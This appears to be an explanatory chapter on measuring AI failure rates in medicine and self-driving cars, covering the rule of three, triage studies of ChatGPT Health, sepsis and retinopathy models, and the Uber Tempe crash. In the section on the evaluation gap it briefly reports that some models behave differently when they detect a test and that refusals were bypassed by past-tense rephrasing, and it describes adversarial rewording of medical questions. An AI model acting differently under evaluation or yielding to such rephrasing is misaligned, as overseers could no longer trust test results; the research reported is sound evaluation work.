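If the system fails on each scan with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n scans without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, as it was for rare road scenes. A system that fails once in 2,000 scans has a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 without a mistake. For a system that fails once in 100, the chance is about one in 23,000. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the highest failure rate that the test leaves open is the p for which

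(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. The *rule of three* is that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

For the 1,000 scans, the limit is 0.3%. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one such test in 20 would show no failures. It doesn't mean that this system's rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand. A single failure in the test would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.47% for 1,000 scans.

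Only cases in which the failure could have happened count towards n, and a system can miss a disease only in patients who have it. If 100 of the 1,000 patients were sick, a test with no false negatives is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%. If only 10 were sick, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26%. At that prevalence, developers would need about 100,000 scans to lower the limit to 0.3%, unless they collected extra scans from sick patients.

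### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. By 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, though Waymo has since driven many times that number.

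Developers can learn about injuries much sooner than deaths. RAND, the research institute that published the calculation, puts reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough evidence of a rate at least that low. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence of a low death rate, because fatal crashes may have different causes.

Showing that the cars are safer than people takes far longer. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would still kill someone about every 115 million miles, and would have only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Its developers would have to compare its deaths with the number expected from human drivers. Over 5 billion miles, they could expect about 44 deaths, against 55 for human drivers, which is roughly the smallest difference that chance would be unlikely to explain. Kalra and Paddock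 concluded that test driving alone could take billions of miles, and called for new testing methods and regulation that can adapt.

### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. If the system tends to fail on all of a patient's scans or none of them, the effective n for 1,000 scans from 100 patients, ten from each, is closer to 100 than to 1,000, and the limit is closer to 3%.

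Using a test to predict failures also assumes that the test cases are representative of the cases the system will meet. Test drives on dry suburban streets reveal little about how a car will drive in snow. The mix of cases matters too. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89% for six models that judged how urgently patients needed care. Half of the 50 test cases needed the emergency department immediately, so a program that sent everyone there would have scored 50%. The models handled the emergencies well but confused the milder cases more often, so they would probably score lower on a typical day's patients, few of whom have an emergency.

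Finally, the software has to stay the same. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, reviewers judged 25.8% of GPT-3.5's responses to medical prompts inappropriate, compared with 16% for GPT-4. Yet 21.5% of the responses that had been appropriate with GPT-3.5 were inappropriate in updated models. An update that reduces failures overall can still introduce new ones. Strictly speaking, every update to a self-driving car restarts the count of 275 million miles. Developers can reasonably argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small change, but they need tests to support that.

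### Simulation and closed courses

In a simulator, developers can run driving software through a dangerous scene thousands of times without endangering anyone. They can also replay a real near miss with new software, or make the other car approach a little faster. On a closed course, they can test a real car against staged hazards, such as a dummy pushed into its path. This is slower, but it includes real sensors, brakes and wet asphalt.

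Both methods save miles because they skip the uneventful ones. To calculate a car's failure rate, multiply how often each kind of scene occurs by how often the car fails in it, then add the results. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close once every 100,000 miles. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles to encounter 3,000 such scenes, but a simulator can generate them quickly. If the software handles all 3,000, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% for its failure rate in cut-ins. Failures in cut-ins would then occur at most once per 100 million miles.

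This conclusion holds only if the simulated cut-ins resemble real ones and the developers know how often real ones occur. If low sun blinds the cameras in one of every 200 real cut-ins, and the simulator leaves out the sun, the car could get a perfect score in simulation and still fail five times as often as the limit allows. Running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. Developers can compare the simulator with recorded drives, but those recordings contain few of the rare scenes for which developers most need the simulator.

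Written patient cases, called *vignettes*, are also a kind of simulation. Researchers who use them to test medical chatbots have to assume that a chatbot responds to a vignette as it would to a patient's own message.

### How a test can flatter a system

Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, which can include published exam questions and their answers. A model may then remember an answer that it could not have worked out. A model that can solve 70% of new questions will score 79% on a test if it has memorized 30% of the answers. Publishing a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, therefore makes it less useful. Developers may also tune their models to do well on the best-known benchmarks.

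Vignettes are usually tidier than real messages because clinicians write them and include the facts that matter. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* tested a language model on 24 cases with warning signs of a serious condition, each written in different styles. The model understated the urgency of 10 cases when the prompt was in a patient's style and 3 when it was in a specialist's. The sample is small and the difference is barely statistically significant, but a test written entirely by specialists would not have shown it.

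Exam formats help as well, because models can exploit clues in the list of options, as the quizzes with missing images showed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *evaluation gap* for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world, and gives three reasons for it. First, many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to, for example because models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. Second, good scores don't reliably predict behavior in use. When researchers trained language models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores barely changed. Third, nobody can think of every failure in advance. Some models that had learned to refuse harmful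 requests complied when users rephrased the requests in the past tense.

Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues write about general-purpose AI, so their evidence applies more to chatbots than to software that only reads scans or drives. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes the same gap between tests and real use in 28 deployments across education, health care, software and law. The cases were chosen to support an argument, so they show that the gap occurs in several fields but not how common it is.

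In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gap by changing the questions. They started with MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, on which 16 models had a median score of 86%. Telling the models that more than one option could be correct lowered this to 80%. For each model, the researchers then took 100 questions it had answered correctly and had an AI attacker modify them over up to five rounds, adapting its changes to the model's replies. The attacker could add irrelevant stories, insert misleading hints, include physiologically impossible values, or reverse a question to ask which treatment is *not* appropriate.

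Under this pressure, 94% of the correct answers became wrong. Even the most resilient model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69%. HealthBench is OpenAI's set of open-ended health questions with grading rules written by physicians. The six best models on HealthBench failed on more than 70% of the cases under similar attacks.

The study shows that a high MedQA score is poor evidence that a model will stay correct when someone changes the question. Its figures don't mean that the models would give wrong advice to 94% of patients, because the attacker kept trying until it succeeded or ran out of rounds. If each round had an independent 43% chance of success, five rounds would defeat 94% of answers. Some of the original answers were probably lucky guesses, which would fail under almost any change. Patients also add irrelevant stories and mistaken beliefs, but they don't choose them to make the model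 fail. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### The ChatGPT Health study

A test can also make a system look worse than it is. This possibility is central to a dispute about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on January 7, 2026. The system answers health questions from members of the public and advises them how urgently to see a clinician, a decision known as *triage*.

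Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 patient scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as laboratory results. They presented each of these 60 cases in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, in obstacles to getting care, and in whether the patient passed on misleading reassurance or alarm, such as a friend saying that it was nothing serious.

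Three physicians set the reference answers on a four-level scale. A meant monitoring at home, B seeing a doctor within weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and half had two acceptable levels. ChatGPT Health had to give a short explanation, a single letter and a confidence rating. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the prompt told it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

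Among vignettes with one correct level, ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the scale, with 93% correct at level B and 77% at level C. At level A it recommended too much care in 65% of responses. At level D it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 33 of 64 responses (52%), choosing level C each time.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. But that finding rests on 64 responses to only four vignettes, based on two scenarios. One was a worsening asthma attack, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma scenario accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other five came from ketoacidosis cases that included laboratory results. When the ketoacidosis cases gave only symptoms, ChatGPT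 Health sent every patient to the emergency department.

When the journal's reviewers asked about this, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four classic emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health gave the correct triage level in all 128 responses. Across both sets, it under-triaged 33 of 192, or 17%. One reviewer objected in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times", because most of the variations hardly affected its answers.

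The same objection applies to the good result. If the 128 responses were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 2.3%. If they amount to only four trials, one for each scenario, the exact formula puts that limit at 53%. The study therefore can't establish how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, whether half the time or almost never.

The test does give good evidence of specific failures. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's response identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, then reassured the patient, who could still speak in full sentences. The team also checked when a banner linking to a suicide crisis line appeared. For one patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, laboratory results should have made no difference, but the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case did not include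 them and in none of the 16 when it included normal results.

### The reply about format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. In March 2026, David Fraile Navarro and colleagues in Australia had more specifically blamed the exam format, in which the model must choose a lettered answer using only the information in the message and can't ask questions.

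Their first experiment compared this exam format with messages written in a patient's style, using 17 scenarios and five leading models. The models were right 70.1% of the time with the patient-style messages and 63.6% with the exam format. The difference was much larger for one asthma emergency. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, but recommended it every time when they could answer freely. Two Claude models showed no such difference.

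The experiment had weaknesses. Language models wrote the scenarios under a physician's direction, and the natural condition changed several things at once. The team then ran a closer replication, using the original 60 vignettes and six models, and changed its conclusion as a result. The replication appears in the October version of the paper, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The earlier title said "not model capability", without the "only".

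| Format | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style message, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free text now did slightly worse than the original prompt overall, and much worse on the emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their first claim, that natural conversation improves triage, does not hold in general. Their new argument is about scoring. Two language models converted each free-text answer into a letter, and they scored every under-triaged answer on the emergency vignettes as a C. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department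 if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The models scored the main recommendation and ignored the conditions attached to it.

A patient who follows such an answer will probably reach the emergency department in time, but one who remembers only "be seen today" may not. The clinician who checked a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe, and disagreed with the original study's judgment that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. But only one clinician checked the answers, and the sample was small and selected to include difficult cases.

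A related experiment suggests that the format has its effect late, when the model chooses its answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of three smaller models as they read the same vignettes. A simple classifier could tell from that activity whether a case was an emergency, with an AUC of at least 0.95 in either format. The information was harder to recover when a model had to choose a letter. The smallest model scored 17 percentage points lower on multiple choice than on free text, but a larger one from the same family scored 10 points higher, so no general correction can convert an exam score into a score for natural use.

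### What each side established

Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, could recognize signs of danger and still recommend waiting. Their 52% figure covers only four vignettes, so it is not a sound estimate for emergencies in general. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the rate measured on those vignettes can range from 17% to 50% in the same six models, depending on the format.

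Fraile Navarro's team did not show that the format caused ChatGPT Health's errors. With the original prompt, their six models under-triaged emergencies in only 17% of responses, so requiring a letter as the answer does not by itself produce a rate of 52%. The comparison is imperfect because they used only the basic variant of each vignette, without the added reassurance or obstacles to care. ChatGPT Health made one error on those four variants. Its higher overall rate could come from the other variants, from the smaller model behind it, or from chance, and neither team ran the experiment that would separate these explanations. The reply also does not address the crisis banner, which is part of the product, because Fraile Navarro's team tested several companies' underlying models without their consumer apps.

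Later tests with other cases still find missed emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026), ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses to questions about breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Even if the 50 responses were independent, 4 errors would be consistent with a true error rate of about 2% to 19%. Asking a model how sure it is doesn't seem to help much in spotting these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of the answers they rated, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

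Neither side of the ChatGPT Health dispute tested a conversation. About 60% of the free-text answers in the replication gave advice that depended on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient, but the test ended before the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose giving the patient's answers from a fixed script and scoring the advice at the end. That would show whether a model recommends going to the emergency department once the patient reports high ketones. Only a study with real users could show whether a worried person at home would check their ketones.

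## Diagnostic AI in clinics and in patients' hands

*Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half used exam-style questions, and only 5% used data from real patients. There is less evidence from clinics, but it shows that some systems made more errors there than in tests. Even a system whose error rates stay the same can disappoint doctors, because fewer of their patients are ill than in the tests, so a larger share of its positive results are false.

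### How many positive results are right

A doctor who receives a positive result wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. The *positive predictive value* is the share of positive results that are right, and it depends on prevalence as well as on the system:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

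The numerator is the share of people tested who are true positives, and the denominator adds the share who are false positives. The table applies the formula to 10,000 people tested by a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Positive results that are right | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 500 |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 100 |
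| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 1 |

The system has the same sensitivity and specificity in every row. But at a prevalence of 1%, there are 99 healthy people for every sick one, and each of them has a 10% chance of a false alarm. A positive result always multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 9 here, so odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11. For half of the positive results to be right at that prevalence, the specificity would have to be about 99.1%. Negative results become more reliable as a disease gets rarer. At 1%, only 10 of the 8,920 people the system clears are ill.

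Developers often test diagnostic AI on sets with a high proportion of sick patients. Sensitivity and specificity may carry over to a clinic, but the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, will be lower if fewer patients there have the disease. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested Google's system for diabetic eye disease and measured a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. Only 3.7% of patients in the Indian clinics had severe disease, and 50.7% of the system's positive results were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 96% would have been correct in a test set where half the patients had severe disease. A positive predictive value of 50.7% is still good for screening, because a positive result leads to an eye examination and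 not straight to treatment.

### A sepsis model at new hospitals

False alarms cause more trouble with sepsis, because it is uncommon even in hospitals and staff have to respond to an alert quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of medical records software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction tool for 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to Contagion's *Evaluation of sepsis prediction tool raises questions about proprietary tools*. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It also raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about 12% of the patients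 it flagged had sepsis.

Part of the gap arose because Epic and the researchers disagreed about how to identify sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by relying on these orders and still give no useful warning.

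Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At thresholds that found 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, up from 7% to 14%. The new version is better, but 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Much of this is because only about 2% to 6% of the patients in the analysis had the condition.

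The threshold that found 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have found fewer cases. The model did worst at two large referral centers, where patients were sicker and more of them developed sepsis after admission. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would reduce the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, though doctors were probably already treating many of them.

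In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of Boston-area hospitals, without showing doctors the scores. Across 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.89. But 68% of these patients went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Among those admitted to the hospital, the AUC was 0.75. The result also depended on the definition of sepsis. Under three established definitions, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the overall AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. What the software should count as sepsis is therefore still unsettled, and two hospitals could judge the same software differently.

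Even the way evaluators count alerts makes a large difference. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) counted them in two ways for 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, also near Boston. The usual method takes one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. By this method, the AUC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one.

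This method leaves out false alerts from earlier in the stays of patients who later developed sepsis. It also favors the model because patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, while those with sepsis stayed almost a week. The researchers then scored the model hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues got higher AUCs, 0.75 to 0.85, when they scored individual predictions with a 12-hour window. The difference may be because Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients.

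Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after one sounds. When Tuttle's team simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, because an early false alert could mute a later correct one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts. Staff cannot respond to dozens of alerts for each real case, so hospitals may have little choice but to mute some, but they should measure how many useful warnings they lose.

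Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one. None of the three evaluations measured whether the new version saves lives. The alerts were live in the four health systems, so some may have prompted the tests and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis. The two silent evaluations avoid that problem because clinicians did not see the alerts, but for the same reason they could not show whether the alerts help patients.

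### Mammograms at a cancer center

A hospital can also test a system on its own past patients before using it. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York did this with Transpara, a program that reads screening mammograms and has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Many of the center's patients have had breast cancer before or have a high risk of it. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) reported the results from a radiology conference.

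The researchers chose four groups of 200 mammograms, two with cancer and two without. In one group, radiologists had found the cancer at screening. Transpara rated 73% of these mammograms high risk and 19% intermediate, which together just exceeds the vendor's benchmark of 90%. But only about 80% had both an elevated rating and a mark in the correct place. A radiologist who followed the mark in the other cases could have examined healthy tissue.

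In the second cancer group, radiologists had seen nothing worrying on the mammograms, but the women were diagnosed with cancer within 18 months. Transpara rated 36% of these mammograms high risk. That figure is hard to judge, because some of the cancers were probably too small to see at the time, and any the program flagged were ones the radiologists had passed over. Still, a hospital that buys such a program mainly to catch cancers its radiologists miss should expect it to flag far fewer than 90% of them.

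The vendor's other benchmark was to rate more than 60% of healthy women low risk, so up to 40% could receive an elevated rating. If 5 in 1,000 women screened have cancer, a program that barely met this benchmark would give an elevated rating to about 400 of the 1,000, and about 1% of those 400 would have cancer. A radiologist can use such a rating to decide which scans to examine for longer, but it is far too weak to count as a diagnosis.

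### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, *diabetic retinopathy*, may cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take ten weeks to reply. Google's system could in principle give a result in ten minutes.

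In an early test on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening program, the system had a sensitivity of 97%, against 74% for human graders, and a specificity of 96%, against 98%. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, which reports these results, included only *gradable* photographs, meaning those clear enough to judge.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then studied how nurses used the system in 11 Thai clinics. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Google's engineers had designed the system to reject unclear pictures, and it rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs. If photographs of patients with disease were rejected as often as everyone else's, a system with 97% sensitivity on the rest could give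 an immediate correct warning to at most about 78% of those patients. A test of any size that included only photographs clear enough to grade could not have shown this.

Each rejection was a signaled failure, so nobody left with a false belief about their eyes. But the clinics had to tell these patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images. The system also needed to upload every image, and one nurse said that because of the slow internet, her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

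*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how eye specialists began reviewing the rejected pictures together with the patient's medical records, and referred only the patients who needed it. This remedy did not change the software.

Later results were better. A 2022 study by Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, where the system gave its results on the spot. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked the same photographs, and the specificities were almost identical. The system and its users therefore did the intended task well under clinic conditions, but the study excluded patients whose eyes the staff could not photograph at all. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence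 Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, said the study also left open whether the system would bring its expected benefits, such as more patients following up on their referrals.

Screening also changes the mix of cases left to find. In another Thai study, the system's sensitivity fell from 95.0% in the first round to 90.1% when the same program photographed patients again two years later. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* attributes the drop to harder cases, presumably because the first round had already found the obvious ones. Sensitivity measured at launch may therefore be too high an estimate for later years, even if the software and cameras stay the same.

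In India, the system had screened more than 600,000 patients when Brant and colleagues, a team from Google and its partners, checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. The system graded four patients with severe disease too mildly, but still high enough for a referral, so every severe case in the sample received one. Because there were about 140 severe cases, the true miss rate could be up to about 2%, by the rule of three. The sample also included only photographs on which three graders could agree, which probably excluded some of the hardest to grade.

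Poor photographs remained a problem. Staff in India took up to three pictures of each eye and used drops to widen the pupils if all three failed, yet the system still rejected 20.9% of the sampled images, compared with 13.1% for the human graders. For patients over 60 the system rejected 32.5%, possibly because cataracts and narrow pupils are more common at that age. Out of every 10,000 patients, the system would reject the images of about 2,090 and wrongly report severe disease in about 270. Some of the patients with rejected images do need an eye doctor, for cataracts for example, but the rejections create far more extra appointments than those false alarms.

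Google's results don't apply to every similar product. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several systems in India and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14% to 96%. The system with the best overall accuracy found only 68.3% of cases, below the 85% benchmark the FDA had set for the trial of another such product. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a commercial system trained on hospital photographs of dilated eyes. Field workers in India used it with handheld cameras, going from house to house and without dilating pupils. Its sensitivity was about 72%, and only about 30% of the eyes it flagged needed a referral.

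### People using chatbots

A nurse with an eye camera knows what the system needs, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention and how to interpret the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reported a randomized experiment on this with 1,298 people in the UK.

Each participant received up to two of ten written scenarios and imagined being the patient. One scenario described a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four others had listed the plausible conditions. Three groups each talked to a chatbot based on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+).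 A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

Given the full scenarios, the models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group. The difference between the models alone and the people using them was much larger for naming a relevant condition.

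| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model mentions it while talking with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| Participant names it in the final answer | under 34.5% |

The control group did better than the chatbot users here, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The drop between the first two rows occurred largely because the models lacked information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out something important, and only 7 of those 16 participants supplied more later. Two people with the headache scenario both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about. GPT-4o advised that person to get emergency care and the other to lie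 down in a dark room, although the scenario described bleeding around the brain.

Participants then left out about half of the relevant conditions that the models mentioned. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and about a third were right. Of the conditions that participants wrote down, 39% were right, so participants were barely able to tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

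The models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well people did when using them. The models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about conditions where their users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did badly on different scenarios. Developers who test a medical chatbot on simulated patients could therefore miss most of its failures with the public.

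The participants were not ill and were paid £2.25. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. Between August and October 2024, the participants used models from that year, which are now well behind current ones. Newer models probably have more medical knowledge, but lack of knowledge was a small part of the problem. Bean and colleagues think better models could either help users or widen the gap between a model's knowledge and what its users learn from it. Models that ask more questions should help with the missing information, and the newer models in the replication of the ChatGPT Health study sometimes asked them.

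Language models can do better when the patient doesn't have to manage the conversation. At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, a language model reviewed urgent care visits in the background and reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment across tens of thousands of patients, according to Handler. OpenAI collaborated on the project, so it had an interest in the result.

### What a wrong diagnosis does to a patient

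A missed diagnosis harms patients mostly by delaying treatment, and how much harm the delay does depends on the disease. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% rise in mortality. If the delay itself is the cause and the increases compound, a patient with a 10% risk of dying would have a risk of about 12.7% after six hours. Diabetic eye disease progresses over years. Brant and colleagues note that half of untreated eyes with the severe form of its most advanced stage go blind within five years, and treatment greatly reduces that risk.

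When a disease progresses slowly, the next screening can catch what the last one missed, though sometimes too late to prevent all the damage. Of the Thai patients whose first screening found moderate disease, 25% had sight-threatening disease by the second. Sepsis progresses too fast to wait for another screening, so if the model misses a case, the patient depends on a doctor or nurse noticing it.

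A negative result also affects what people do next. A patient who is told a scan is clear may ignore new symptoms for a while, and the next doctor who sees the result may look for other causes of them. A negative result doesn't prompt another test, so if it is wrong, the first sign is often that the disease gets worse.

A false positive usually prompts another test, which often exposes the error. For a patient at a Thai clinic, that second test could mean a journey, lost wages and days of worry, all of which Beede's team wanted to prevent. After a mammogram, it can mean a biopsy. No quick test can confirm or rule out sepsis, so a false alarm may lead doctors to give unnecessary antibiotics while the real cause of the symptoms goes untreated.

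False positives can also harm other patients. Each needless referral in Thailand uses an appointment with one of a few hundred specialists, which may delay treatment for someone who is going blind. In the four American health systems, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 sepsis alerts for every one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours.

People who consult a chatbot at home may have no nurse nearby and no second screening scheduled. In Bean's experiment, participants in every group, with or without a chatbot, tended to choose less care than the patient needed. A real patient who made that choice at home might have no one else to catch the mistake.

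## Self-driving cars on public roads

To drive safely, a car's software has to perceive what is on the road, predict how it will move, decide what to do, and recognize when to stop. Mistaking a pedestrian for a parked vehicle is a failure of perception. If the software identifies the pedestrian but wrongly predicts that she will wait at the curb, it has failed at prediction. Deciding what to do includes choosing which rule to follow when two conflict. When the software recognizes a situation the car can't handle, it has to pause or end the trip where a stationary car does no harm.

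Real failures often involve more than one stage. A car at 40 mph covers about 59 feet every second, which leaves little time to make up for an early mistake.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

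The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and traveling at 44 mph. The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and it kept changing her classification.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
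| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
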